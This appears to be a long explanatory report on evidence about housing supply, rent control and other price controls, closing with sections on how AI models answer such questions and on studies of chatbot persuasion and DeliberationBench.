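|---|---|---|---|
| Many more homes in the region | Lower rents | 27–36 | 35–52 |
| Many more homes in the region | Lower home prices | 31–39 | 36–49 |
| Fewer new cars | Dearer used cars | 86–87 | 7–8 |
| Free trade agreements | Cheaper goods | 49–51 | 21–25 |
| Better fertiliser | Cheaper grain | 58–60 | 25–26 |
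| More trained plumbers | Lower wages for other plumbers | 48–50 | 17–19 |

Homeowners and renters gave similar answers, so doubts that more housing lowers rents and prices don't seem to come from owners protecting the value of their homes. Answers also changed little when the question was shorter or when it attributed the extra homes to better building technology instead of a new law. The surveys covered only the public, so they don't show exactly how far the public's views differ from experts' views.

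Some answers about home prices may not be mistakes, because a law that allows more building can make the land under a house more valuable even while it lowers rents. Questions about rents are therefore a better test of what people understand, and people did slightly worse on them.

The answers were also unstable. People who took two of the surveys gave the same answer about housing only 40% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among three options. In *Housing supply skepticism* (American Economic Association, 2025), Christopher Elmendorf describes the public as confused rather than convinced that building raises prices.

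That description may go too far. The researchers changed the wording between surveys, which could have caused some of the inconsistency. When they asked a similar question twice in the third survey, 64% of people gave the same answer about rents, compared with 77% for the other markets. In that survey, 70% of the people who were confident in their prediction expected more homes to raise rents, compared with 41% of the less confident.

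People had firmer views about whom to blame. They could choose up to three of eleven listed groups as responsible for high housing costs in their area. They most often chose developers and landlords, and few chose homeowners or anti-development activists. Of those who answered twice, 87% blamed at least one of the same groups both times, though someone who picked three groups at random each time would do so 66% of the time. But people who blamed developers or landlords were likely to do so again.

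### Rents near a new building

Developers try to build where they expect rents to rise, so simply comparing rents near new buildings with rents elsewhere would make the buildings seem to raise rents even if they had no effect. Researchers avoid this problem by studying buildings whose timing or location was partly accidental, for example because of construction delays or fires.

*Supply Skepticism Revisited* (Been, Ellen and O'Regan, 2025) reviews this research. The table shows the main studies of nearby rents, with figures from the review's March 2024 version.

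| Place | Comparison | Effect on nearby rents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income areas of 11 US cities | Homes within 250 metres of a large new building, against homes further away or near buildings that opened later | 5–7% lower |
| New York | Homes near finished high-rises, against homes near sites with a permit but no finished building | 1% lower for each 10% added to the housing on the spot |
| San Francisco | Homes near new buildings on sites where a fire had damaged the old one | 1.2–2.3% lower |
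| Minneapolis | Homes within 300 metres of a new building, against homes 300–800 metres away | No overall effect, but 6.6% higher in the cheapest third of areas and 3.2% lower in the dearest |
| New York, before a tax change | Homes near sites where developers rushed to get permits | 1.8% higher for each 1% due to be added |

The first study, *Supply Shock Versus Demand Shock* (2020) by Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed, found that new buildings took in many high-income households who would otherwise have competed for older homes nearby. This outweighed any effect the buildings had in making the area more attractive.

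The last two results are weaker evidence against building than they look. The Minneapolis study did not use a natural experiment, so developers may have chosen places where cheap homes were about to become more expensive. In the second New York study, rents rose after the city issued permits but fell back as the new homes opened. Still, the first New York study found no clear fall in rents for the cheapest buildings nearby, so the effect on them remains uncertain.

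The evidence for whole cities is more consistent. A German study isolated the effect of new housing by using construction delays caused by bad weather, which are unrelated to demand. When a town completed 1% more new homes in a year than it otherwise would have, average rents were 0.2% lower, and rents for cheaper homes were lower too.

### How an expensive flat can help someone who can't afford it

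Suppose a lawyer moves from an older flat into a new tower. A teacher moves into the lawyer's old flat, and a cook who had been living with her parents moves into the teacher's. The tower has made a cheaper home available, even though it has no cheaper homes itself. This chain of moves ends when someone leaves no empty home behind, as the cook does. It doesn't help local tenants if the first person to move in comes from another region.

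In *The effect of new market-rate housing construction*, Mast (2023) traced chains of moves starting with 52,000 residents of new buildings in 12 large American cities. He looked up where each resident had lived before, who lived at that address now, and where those people had come from, for six rounds of moves. In the first round, about 20% of those moving within the region came from neighbourhoods with below-median incomes. By the sixth round, 40% did.

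Mast then used a simulation to estimate how many moves the buildings had caused. In the 2019 version of the paper, he reported that 100 new homes lead 45 to 70 people to leave below-median-income neighbourhoods, including 17 to 39 from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, mostly within five years. The lower figures account for people who move in from elsewhere or set up their own households because of the new homes. The Minneapolis Fed's *How new apartments create opportunities for all* gives only the figure of about 70, and a model that learned from popular summaries could easily repeat the optimistic end of the range.

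Research in Helsinki, where population registers record who lives in each home, supports the idea that new housing frees up other homes as people move. Within two years, 100 new homes in the centre freed about 66 in the poorer half of the city's neighbourhoods, including 31 in the poorest fifth. These figures are estimates of moves and don't measure the effect on rents.

### Auckland's zoning reform

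Auckland's adult population grew by 42% between 2001 and 2018, while its number of homes grew by only 29%, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Will Upzoning Deliver Housing Affordability for Everyone?* (2025). In 2016, the city upzoned about three-quarters of its residential land, allowing denser housing there.

The economist Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated the reform's effects by comparing Auckland with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other urban areas chosen to resemble Auckland before the reform. *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025) estimates that the reform roughly doubled building permits per person within five years. *Can zoning reform reduce housing costs?*, the published study of rents, estimates that rents were 23% below the synthetic control after eight years. An earlier version estimated that rents for three-bedroom homes were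 26% to 33% lower after six years.

Government bodies contributed to the boom alongside private developers. Denser zoning let both build more on their land, and Greenaway-McGrevy (2024) found that government bodies' share of new homes rose from 3.1% in the decade before the reform to 9.9% in the six years after it.

The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm reject the claim that Auckland's upzoning reform increased construction. Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth* calls the best-known study of the reform flawed and at odds with the data. That study, Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips (2023), *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland*, compared upzoned areas with areas that were not upzoned and estimated that the reform produced about 21,000 extra homes in five years. Much of the dispute is about how many homes Auckland would have built without the reform, which depends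 on whether one extends the earlier trend or assumes that construction was due for an upswing.

MacroBusiness' *Housing supply con artists exposed again* (2024) adds that the study used a biased sample and ignored the many New Zealanders who emigrated. Emigration could help explain why rents fell, but not why construction rose, since builders have less reason to build when people are leaving. Been and colleagues also say the study of rents accounted for Auckland's falling population during the pandemic.

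*Dispelling myths*, by Donovan and Maltman, reviewed the criticisms for an academic journal and rejected them. It argues that Murray and Helm misunderstood the original methods and used unsuitable data analysis. Maltman isn't neutral, because he has worked with Greenaway-McGrevy on similar research. Their 2024 study, *Going it Alone*, estimates that zoning changes in the smaller city of Lower Hutt tripled permits per person and lowered rents by about 21%. Some of that building probably moved there from nearby, since building across the wider region rose by only 10% to 18%.

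Both cities started building much more soon after changing their rules, which is probably not a coincidence. How much the changes lowered rents is less certain. The reform had added only about 4% to Auckland's housing stock by the time of the first estimates, which seems too little to explain a fall in rents of a quarter or more. Raven Molloy and colleagues studied American regions and concluded that loosening limits on supply would lower rents there only modestly.

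### Why people doubt it

People who see rents rise after a new building goes up nearby have reason to suspect a connection. About seven in ten people in the second survey said that most new housing in their area was in neighbourhoods where prices and rents were rising. In the third, 72% expected luxury housing in a cheaper neighbourhood to raise rents nearby. In UCLA Housing Voice's *Responding to Supply Skepticism with Vicki Been* (2026), Been, a former deputy mayor of New York, recalls hearing the same worry at public meetings, where residents said new buildings would bring wealthier people, along with coffee shops and art galleries that weren't for them.

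A new building gives tenants more homes to choose from, which lowers rents, but it can also make its street more attractive, which raises them. The second effect is mostly local, so rents could rise on that street while falling across the city.

Though reasonable, this explanation has little support in the surveys. People who had noticed new housing in places with rising prices were no more likely than others to think a regional building boom would raise rents. Elmendorf suggests another reason, which is that a region's housing stock changes so slowly that people never see a sudden surplus. By contrast, many had recently seen a shortage of new cars push up the price of used ones.

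Economic theory also gives some reason to doubt that building more housing lowers rents. If moving were free, people would come from other regions until the new homes were no cheaper than homes elsewhere. The evidence that rents fall suggests this happens only partly.

### What lower rents don't settle

A homeowner can accept every study in this section and still oppose a tower because she likes her street as it is. Weighing her preference against lower rents for people who don't live there yet requires a value judgment.

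Whether new housing displaces existing residents is partly a factual question. Kate Pennington found that new buildings in San Francisco attracted richer newcomers to the surrounding blocks, but that existing residents within 100 metres became about 17% less likely to move to a poorer area. A neighbourhood can therefore gentrify without pushing people out. Another Bay Area study found slightly more departures among the poorest residents in one dataset and no increase in a second.

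People also disagree about who should benefit first. Damiano (2025), in *Supply Skepticism or Supply Realism?*, accepts that new market-rate housing, which anyone can rent or buy at the going price, can affect rents, but he thinks the benefits for poor tenants are small at best and that rents for lower-quality homes may rise in the short run. Been and colleagues agree that new supply won't be enough for households with very low incomes. Some critics want cities to reserve scarce land for subsidised homes. That would help the people who got one, but it would cost public money and leave others competing for the existing homes.

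### What a model could tell a tenant

There seems to be no published test of how language models answer when asked whether more housing lowers rents. The closest item in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* is about rent control. *HugAgent* (2025) includes questions about taller buildings and falling rents, but it tests whether models can predict an individual's opinions, not how the models themselves answer. Researchers could ask models the questions from Elmendorf's surveys, including the reworded versions, to see whether models answer more consistently than people.

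Suppose a tenant asks an AI model whether an expensive new apartment block on her street will raise her rent. The model can say firmly that adding homes to a region, even expensive ones, generally keeps rents there lower than they would otherwise be, and that her rent may still go up. It should be more careful about the effect on her street. Most of the better studies found slightly lower rents near new buildings, but the results for the cheapest homes are mixed.

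If she asks about a zoning reform instead, the model should add that results depend on how much developers build. It should also say that Auckland's 23% is a high estimate from one city and shouldn't be treated as a forecast for hers. Whether she should support the building or the reform also depends on how she weighs cheaper housing against changes to her neighbourhood.

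## What price controls do

New housing takes years to build, so a tenant facing a large rent increase this autumn may want her city to limit rents instead. Most economists would advise against it. Their basic objection to rent control and other price controls is that a cap below the market price makes buyers want more of a good while sellers offer less.

### A cap on firewood

Suppose firewood sells for $10 a bundle in a town where nobody needs more than one. At that price, 100 people want a bundle and sellers offer 100. Each dollar off the price attracts ten more buyers and leads sellers to offer ten fewer bundles. If the town caps the price at $7, 130 people want a bundle but sellers offer only 70, so 60 people go without.

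Whether buyers gain overall depends on who gets the 70 bundles. If the people willing to pay most get them, buyers as a group are $165 better off, because those who still get firewood save a total of $210 and those who miss out lose $45. If the bundles go at random to the 130 people who want one, buyers are $45 worse off, because some of the wood goes to people who barely want it. Sellers lose $255 in both cases.

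The result changes if sellers can't adjust their supply, perhaps because the wood has to dry for a year. It also changes if the town has only one seller, who can raise the price by holding wood back. The table assumes that this seller's costs rise with output in the same way as competing sellers' costs.

| Sellers | Price without a cap | Bundles sold without a cap | Bundles sold at a $7 cap | People who go without at $7 |
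|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, able to adjust supply | $10 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Many, with a fixed stock of 100 | $10 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| One, able to adjust supply | $13.33 | 67 | 70 | 60 |

When the stock of firewood is fixed, the cap moves money from sellers to buyers without reducing supply, though some of the wood may still go to the wrong people. With a single seller, a cap can even increase supply. At a cap of $10, the seller gains nothing by holding wood back, so sales rise from 67 to 100 and there is no shortage. But a cap below about $6.67 would cut sales below their level without a cap, so the town has to know roughly what firewood costs to produce.

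The stock of rental housing is largely fixed at first but adjustable later. When a city caps rents, its apartment buildings remain, but over the years their owners can spend less on repairs or sell the apartments to people who will live in them.

### What economists and voters think of rent control

In 2012, only 2% of the economists' panel agreed that rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing (Fortune, 2025). Richard Thaler of Chicago suggested on the Clark Center's *Rent Control* page that the next question should be whether the sun revolves around the earth. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale was less dismissive, writing that price controls discourage supply but that without them only the richest 1% could stay in Manhattan.

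The panel's opposition has hardly weakened since. In 2024, President Biden proposed a 5% limit on annual rent increases by large landlords. Weighted by confidence, 74% of the panel disagreed that this limit would make middle-income Americans substantially better off and 2% agreed, according to the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*. The panel later considered a four-year rent freeze for New York's rent-stabilised apartments, where a city board sets the annual increases. Of the 41 members who voted, 32 disagreed that a freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing and 3 agreed, according to the Clark Center's *Housing in New York* page.

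YouGov (2025) found that 58% of Americans favour rent control and 21% oppose it. Even among Republicans, more supported it than opposed it. Redfin's *Roughly 4 in 5 U.S. Residents Believe There Should Be Caps* reports that 82% agreed in 2024 that there should be limits on rent increases, including 79% of Republicans and 78% of homeowners. The question did not use the words "rent control". Voters also backed rent control in the November elections, according to Reason's *Rent control ballot initiatives won almost everywhere* (2026).

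These polls asked the panel what rent control does to the housing stock and asked the public whether it wanted rent control, so they don't strictly measure a gap between expert and public opinion. Several panel members commented that the New York freeze would benefit current tenants.

### San Francisco's winners and losers

The best-known study of rent control supports both sides. In 1994, San Francisco's voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, compared people living in those buildings at the time with people in similar buildings from the 1980s, which stayed exempt. The researchers tracked both groups' addresses for years.

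Covered tenants were 10% to 20% more likely to still be at their 1994 address in the medium to long term, according to the three economists' summary for the Cato Institute. The benefit was worth between $2,300 and $6,600 per person each year. Older people and long-standing tenants gained the most. Some recent arrivals in areas with fast-rising rents became less likely to stay, probably because their landlords had the most to gain from evicting them or paying them to leave.

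Landlords also converted buildings to condominiums for sale or replaced them with new buildings that were exempt. The number of renters in the covered buildings fell by 15% relative to the comparison group. Diamond and colleagues estimate that this raised rents across the city by 5.1%.

The covered tenants gained a total of $2.9 billion in present value, and higher rents cost tenants across the city the same amount. People living in San Francisco in 1994 bore 58% of that cost, so as a group they had a net gain of about $1.2 billion. Future residents, who had no vote in 1994, lost about $1.2 billion. The 15% figure comes from a direct comparison of buildings, but the citywide rent increase and the dollar values are less certain because they come from a model of how people choose neighbourhoods.

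J. W. Mason, an economist at John Jay College in New York, thinks critics of rent control misread the study. He points out in *At Vox, a Conversation on Rent Control* (2026) that a condominium is still a home, so conversions reduce rental housing but not housing in general, and may make condominiums cheaper. A city can also ban conversions, as he says New York effectively did in 2019. That's a good argument about how to design rent control, but cheaper condominiums don't help a newcomer who still can't afford to buy. Diamond and colleagues also found that the converted and rebuilt homes suited richer people, which probably sped up gentrification.

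Mason argues more broadly that cities with rent control usually already have strict limits on building. Landlords there can charge far more than it costs to provide housing because nobody can build next door and undercut them, so a cap reduces that surplus without reducing supply. This resembles the example of the fixed stock of firewood. The argument is weaker for cities where developers would build more if they expected higher rents.

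### What other studies found

*Rent Control* (Kholodilin, 2024) counts the results of studies from many countries since 1967. A free-market think tank published this summary, but Kholodilin's full review appeared in the *Journal of Housing Economics*. The numbers in the table are counts of studies.

| Outcome | Fell | No effect | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled homes | 56 | 6 | 3 |
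| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Supply of housing | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| How often people move | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Mismatch between homes and households | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Home ownership | 5 | 4 | 13 |

Rent control lowers rents for the tenants it covers in 56 of 65 studies and raises rents for other tenants in 14 of 17, so supporters and opponents can each truthfully cite a finding. Some outcomes aren't clearly good or bad. When tenants move less, a family may have avoided displacement, or a widow may have stayed in a large apartment because leaving would mean paying a market rent. Counting studies also gives a mild cap the same weight as a strict freeze and leaves out the size of the effects.

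In 2021, voters in St Paul, Minnesota, approved an unusually strict form of rent control. It limited increases to 3% a year regardless of inflation, did not exempt new buildings, and did not allow larger increases between tenants. Ahern and Giacoletti (2022), in *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul?*, compared property sales there with sales in neighbouring cities and estimated that the vote cut property values by 6% to 7%. The estimate is 4.4% to 5.8% in the 2023 revision, which luu (2026) shared on a forum in *The redistribution of housing wealth caused by rent control*.

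Ahern and Giacoletti also estimated incomes from neighbourhood data to see who gained. Where tenants were relatively rich and small landlords relatively poor, the law transferred about 8.5% of a property's value to the tenants. Where landlords were rich and tenants poor, it transferred less than 1%, probably because rents in poorer areas would not have risen much anyway. A rent cap helps whoever lives in the apartment, regardless of income, unless the city limits it to low-income tenants.

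The later evidence from St Paul is less clear, as Hembre, Starling and Xu (2026) acknowledge in *Housing policies in Saint Paul yield mixed results, data and developers say*. The city issued permits for more than 2,000 homes in 2021, about 1,200 in each of the next two years, and 357 in 2025. Developers told the researchers that investors had been wary of the city since the vote. But the steepest fall came in 2024, after the city had given new buildings a 20-year exemption, and higher interest rates may also have held back construction. Hembre and colleagues say they have no hard data on what caused the decline. One large project that stopped after the vote has restarted since the city made the exemption permanent in 2025.

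Rents in St Paul have fallen by 10% after adjusting for inflation, which supporters of the cap could cite. But rents peaked in October 2020, a year before the vote, and the thousands of homes approved around then may explain much of the fall.

Looser laws seem to do less damage. The table compares three, and the effects are not directly comparable because the researchers measured different things.

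| Law | Yearly limit | New buildings | Rent between tenants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's 1994 extension | 60% of inflation | Exempt | Can reset | 15% fewer renters in covered buildings |
| St Paul, as passed in 2021 | 3% | Covered | Stays capped | Property values 6–7% lower |
| California, 2019 | 5% plus inflation | Exempt for 15 years | Can reset | No detectable loss to conversions in San Diego |

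The San Diego result comes from *Third Generation Rent Control* (Gabriel and Sayantani, 2026), which concludes that a less restrictive cap can avoid the supply losses that stricter laws caused. A limit of 5% plus inflation also protects tenants less, since many landlords would never have raised the rent that much.

Tighter caps still have mixed results. *Effectiveness of Rent Controls* (Pérez García, 2025) found that a 2024 law in Catalonia reduced the number of new tenancies, but its effect on rents was less certain. Donnelly describes a study in which restrictive reforms were associated with 10% fewer rental homes but more homes that the poorest households could afford.

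In June 2026, a New York City board froze rents on about a million stabilised apartments. Mason calculates that the average stabilised building takes in about 50% more than it costs to run, before mortgage payments. But he expects many owners to fall behind on their mortgages if rents stop rising, because they borrowed heavily, and he wants the city to step in quickly when that happens to protect tenants. Gupta, who sits on the board, warns that much of the stabilised stock may not be habitable in 20 years if the freezes continue. A minority of old buildings can be in serious trouble even if the average building is not, and Mason estimates that costs exceed income in fewer than 10% of buildings. He calls the risk to maintenance the most legitimate objection to rent control.

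### Food, fuel and emergency goods

Economists are less united against price limits in emergencies. In 2012, the panel considered a Connecticut bill to ban "unconscionably excessive" prices during severe weather. The Clark Center's *Price Gouging* page shows that 20 of 40 members opposed the bill, 3 supported it and the rest took no side. David Autor of MIT compared the price rises to umbrellas costing more on a rainy day, an efficient way to share out something scarce. Angus Deaton of Princeton supported the bill, writing that efficiency matters less than distribution "under such transitory conditions".

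The panel voted on a similar national law for large companies in 2022. 5% agreed that it would serve the economy well and 65% disagreed, according to Econlib's *Economists' Views on Price Controls*. Many commenters on the Clark Center page complained that nobody had defined an excessive price, which is an objection to the bill's wording more than to the principle. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford called suppressing prices counterproductive but made an exception for short events such as hurricanes.

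The consensus is much stronger on broader controls. According to the Cato Institute, 88% of the panel agreed in September 2024 that widespread price controls create substantial economic distortions. In the same poll, 77% agreed that there was little evidence that price gouging was causing high grocery prices, and nobody disagreed.

The 2024 comparisons showed that voters strongly favour bans on price gouging. They now support price limits well beyond emergencies. *Populist Policies Win Bipartisan Support* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll from September in which Americans in both parties backed government price caps to make life more affordable.

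RetailWire's *Would a price gouging ban restrain inflation?* reports that Gavin Roberts of Weber State University studied price-gouging laws during the pandemic and found that they often led people to buy more than usual, which made shortages worse. Higher prices would have discouraged shoppers from stockpiling goods such as toilet paper, but they would also have been hardest on people who could barely afford a single pack.

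### Why people call it unfair

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler studied these judgements in 1986 by describing business decisions to Canadians over the telephone. In their most famous example, a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the people asked, 82% called this unfair. Only 21% called it unfair when a grocer who had paid 30 cents more for each lettuce raised the price by the same amount.

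People judged landlords the same way. Only a quarter thought it unfair to raise a tenant's rent to cover higher costs, even if the tenant would have to move, but nine in ten thought it unfair to charge a tenant extra because he had just taken a job nearby and was unlikely to leave.

The three researchers concluded that people think a customer is entitled to the usual price and a firm to its usual profit. In this view, a firm may pass on higher costs to protect its profit, but it may not use a shortage to increase it at the customer's expense. This explains why economists and voters can disagree about the same $20 shovel. Economists consider what the higher price will do, such as persuading someone with two shovels to sell one, while voters consider whether the shop has treated its customers properly.

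Knowledge Problem's *Mark Thoma on Price Gouging* notes that shops often keep prices down in a shortage because they know how their customers feel about price increases, and that queues and empty shelves are a common result. Thaler told the panel in 2012 that Connecticut's bill was "not needed", because big firms hold their prices anyway.

The belief that a price cap would leave as many shovels for sale is a factual claim and is often wrong, but no study of supply can refute the belief that a price rise is unfair, because that is a value judgement.

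### The case for targeted controls

Isabella Weber, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, made the best-known recent case for price controls in the Guardian in December 2021. She argues for controls on only a few goods that nearly every household or industry needs, such as oil, gas and basic foods.

When the supply of gas collapses, a higher price can't increase it much for months, but it does raise the cost of electricity, fertiliser and bread. Large firms that would normally fear losing customers can all raise their prices at once, because each expects its rivals to do the same. If the central bank responds by raising interest rates, it reduces spending and employment across the economy without increasing the supply of gas. Weber argues that temporarily limiting the price of gas could do less harm than letting the increase spread to other prices.

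Her case relies on both exceptions from the firewood example: supply that can't respond quickly and sellers with market power. The main weakness in her case is that a high price is useful even when local production is fixed. In 2022, high prices led people to use less gas and brought tankers of liquefied gas to Europe from elsewhere. A government that caps the price has to find another way to do both.

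Germany's "gas price brake", which took effect in 2023, subsidised households' gas but kept their incentive to save it. Weber sat on the commission that designed it. The government subsidised the price down to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, but only for 80% of a household's previous consumption. Suppose a household used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its supplier now charges 20 cents. The discount is 8 cents on 8,000 kilowatt-hours, or €640, however much gas the household uses this year. If it cuts its use by 3,000 kilowatt-hours, it saves €600, the full market price of that gas. With an ordinary cap at 12 cents, it would save only €360.

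Britain's policy was closer to an ordinary price cap. From October 2022, it limited the price of each unit of energy however much a household used, so people saved less by turning down the heating than they would have without the cap. Spain and Portugal capped the price of gas for power stations. This made electricity cheaper, but Spain also burned more gas and exported more power to France, partly because many French nuclear reactors were out of service.

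The German design had its own drawbacks. Households that had used the most gas got the largest discounts, and many of them were well off. Suppliers also had less reason to keep prices low, since the government covered any increase on 80% of past use. It is hard to say how much gas the brake itself saved. Oliver Ruhnau and colleagues estimated that Germany used 23% less gas in the second half of 2022 than expected for the weather, but that was before the brake began. Their result shows how much people can cut their gas use in a crisis, and so how much saving a badly designed cap could have prevented.

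### If a user asks whether rent control works

Economists broadly agree that a cap well below the market price causes shortages when supply can adjust, and that strict rent control helps current tenants but tends to shrink the supply of rental homes. They agree less about mild or temporary limits. *Economists clash over price controls in addressing affordability challenges* (Medill on the Hill, 2026) reports that economists close to the Democratic Party disagreed at a February 2026 meeting about whether price controls would make life more affordable. The Climate and Community Institute (2026) argues for national rent control as quick relief while cities build more housing. The evidence from San Diego suggests that some caps can work alongside a healthy housing supply.

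A model that replies "economists say rent control doesn't work" is therefore leaving out half of the evidence. The panel voted on the amount and quality of affordable housing, not on whether tenants with controlled rents benefit. A better answer would be something like this:

> Rent control usually helps people who already have a controlled apartment, because they pay less and are more likely to be able to stay. It usually makes things harder for people who are still looking, because landlords take some apartments off the rental market and other rents rise. Nearly all leading economists doubt that it improves the supply of affordable housing. The damage tends to be smaller if the law exempts new buildings, limits conversions and allows increases that keep up with costs. Whether rent control is worthwhile depends partly on how much you value protecting current tenants compared with helping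 future ones.

If the user names a city, the model should look up the law there before predicting its effects. "Rent control" can mean St Paul's original 3% limit or California's 5% plus inflation, and a tenant or voter needs to know which kind of limit applies or is being proposed.

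## What happens when a model corrects a popular belief

A model that explains how strict rent control shrinks the supply of rental homes contradicts what many of its users believe. Just telling people what economists think usually changes their views only a little, but a model can also give reasons and answer objections. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by the political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, tested how much this helps. About a third of the people who had seen no warning about ChatGPT's politics gave up an economic belief after three exchanges with it.

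### Three rounds with ChatGPT

In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison showed Americans two opposing statements on each of six topics. People chose the one closer to their own view, then rated how strongly they agreed with it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the statements in the middle column.

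| Topic | Belief the model tried to change | Statement representing economists |
|---|---|---|
| Government budgets | A government in financial trouble should cut spending, as a household must | Deficits are a tool for managing the economy and not necessarily a problem |
| Rent control | It improves the amount and quality of affordable housing | It harms both |
| Immigration | Each job an immigrant takes is one job fewer for a US citizen | Immigration expands the economy and can create jobs for citizens |
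| Trade deficits | They shrink factories and send jobs abroad | They can mean lower prices and more investment |
| Tax cuts | They pay for themselves through growth | They usually reduce revenue |
| Buying American | It keeps jobs in the country and makes it wealthier | It doesn't make the country wealthier if the goods cost more |

The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1. The researchers told the model to act as a political persuasion expert and win the person over to the economists' consensus, using whatever arguments, tone and style would work best. They required it to be truthful but let it determine what the consensus was.

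The experiment shows what a model can do when someone instructs it to argue for the economists' side. ChatGPT doesn't normally do this. Someone who asks it about rent control hasn't asked for a debate, and OpenAI's rules favour a balanced answer.

Among people who had seen no warning, average agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points, and 34% reversed their view, either switching to the economists' statement or no longer agreeing with their own at all. Agreement fell among both Democrats and Republicans. Most of the drop probably came from the people who reversed their view. If they had started at 3 on the scale, they would account for about 1.03 of the 1.20 points, and everyone else's agreement would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point on average.

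Some of the change may also have nothing to do with the model. Everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so no comparison group showed how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Answers to questions like these can be unstable, as they were in Elmendorf's housing surveys. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just given the answer economists reject, so anyone who switched sides by chance would count as a success for the model. Chance can't explain all of the change, because people who had seen a warning about the model's politics changed their answers less than people who hadn't.

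The researchers asked about the belief again only right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which makes a lasting effect plausible. But a false belief about trade may be more likely to return than a conspiracy theory, because a factory closing or a campaign speech could revive it.

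Asking the same question again also can't distinguish people who understood the argument from people who only learned which answer the model gave. A question about a different price control would be a better test, because someone who understands why a rent cap reduces supply should be able to predict what a cap on firewood prices would do.

People who moved towards the economists' view didn't always become more accurate, either. The statement about buying American makes claims about both jobs and national wealth. Bombardini and colleagues estimated that the federal rules did create some jobs, at a high price, so a person who abandoned the whole statement might become more accurate about wealth and less accurate about jobs. The statement on government budgets is about what a government *should* do, which evidence alone can't settle. A model that separated findings from values would have split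 both statements before trying to correct people's views on them.

### Changing minds about rent control without a chatbot

A group of economists in Barcelona has spent several years trying to correct the belief that rent control makes affordable housing more available. Busom, Lopez-Mayan and colleagues (2021), in *Dispelling Misconceptions about Economics*, compared a plain explanation with a refutation, which names the mistaken belief and explains why it is wrong. In the laboratory, both moved people moderately towards the experts' view, and the refutation did no better than the plain explanation. Among students taking economics, the refutation worked better than ordinary teaching but, again, no better than the plain explanation.

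The group then put the refutation into a video, which worked better than the text, apparently because it held people's attention. About a third of participants still kept their original belief. Only a third of ChatGPT's users reversed their view, which looks like a worse result, but the studies used different people, questions and measures. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that a conversation with a model is far more effective than a good video.

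In *Do giving voice and social information help in revising a misconception*, Brandts, Busom and Lopez-Mayan (2025) tested two additions to the video. Asking people to explain their original belief and comment on the video made no difference. Telling them how many earlier viewers had changed their minds helped only when the researchers broke the figures down by what those viewers had originally believed and why. The researchers didn't reply to what people wrote, as a chatbot would, so the first result doesn't rule out a benefit from conversation.

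Ideology predicted who believed in rent control at the start, but not who changed their mind. The same was true of zero-sum thinking, the idea that one group's gain is usually another's loss.

People who changed their belief about the effects of rent control were also more likely to say they would vote against it in a referendum. That may be a reasonable response, but the group designed its messages to communicate the policy's harmful effects. A model that corrects only the belief about supply can likewise influence a vote without recommending how to vote. This is a reason for it to also mention the existing tenants who gain.

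### Do chatbots move people as informed discussion would?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging whether a model changes people's political views for the better by comparing those changes with the ones seen in a deliberative poll. In this method, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

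The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss one group of proposals, such as changes to taxes or voting rules, with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The others talked to a model about travel. The political conversations were closer to ordinary use than the experiment with GPT-4.1, because the models weren't told to persuade anyone. Their only instruction was to keep their name and maker secret.

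About 44% of the people who discussed a proposal said the conversation had changed their views. On political questions, the average person's answers moved by 0.94 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a model. This association was statistically significant and was absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though people enjoyed some much more than others.

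Deliberation in the original polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations barely changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more than a political opponent in a discussion group would, but did not test this.

A deliberative poll is an attractive standard because people can accept the process as fair without agreeing beforehand which way opinions should move. It is also a better standard than checking whether a model moves equal numbers of people left and right, because accurate information can easily favour one side.

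But agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't show that either the citizens or the model got the facts right. Organisers choose the briefing materials and the experts. A model that has learned from similar experts' writing may move people the same way because it repeats the same facts, along with any mistakes. The test also looks for a pattern across many proposals, so a model could match it overall and still push people the opposite way on one of them.

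The choice of proposals limits what the result can show about economic questions. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* lists all 65 proposals, and more than half are about how chatbots should behave. None is about trade, housing supply or price controls. The closest are proposals on taxes and benefits, such as a wealth tax, a lower corporate tax rate and a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult.

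Those proposals also ask whether people support a policy, which mixes facts with values. For a factual question, such as who pays a tariff, records of import prices are a better standard than any discussion. Deliberation is a better standard for judging whether the tariff is worth having, because citizens have as much right as economists to weigh cheap goods against factory jobs. Hewitt and colleagues themselves advise against training models to match the polls, partly because a model that gave people better information than the organisers did could score worse.

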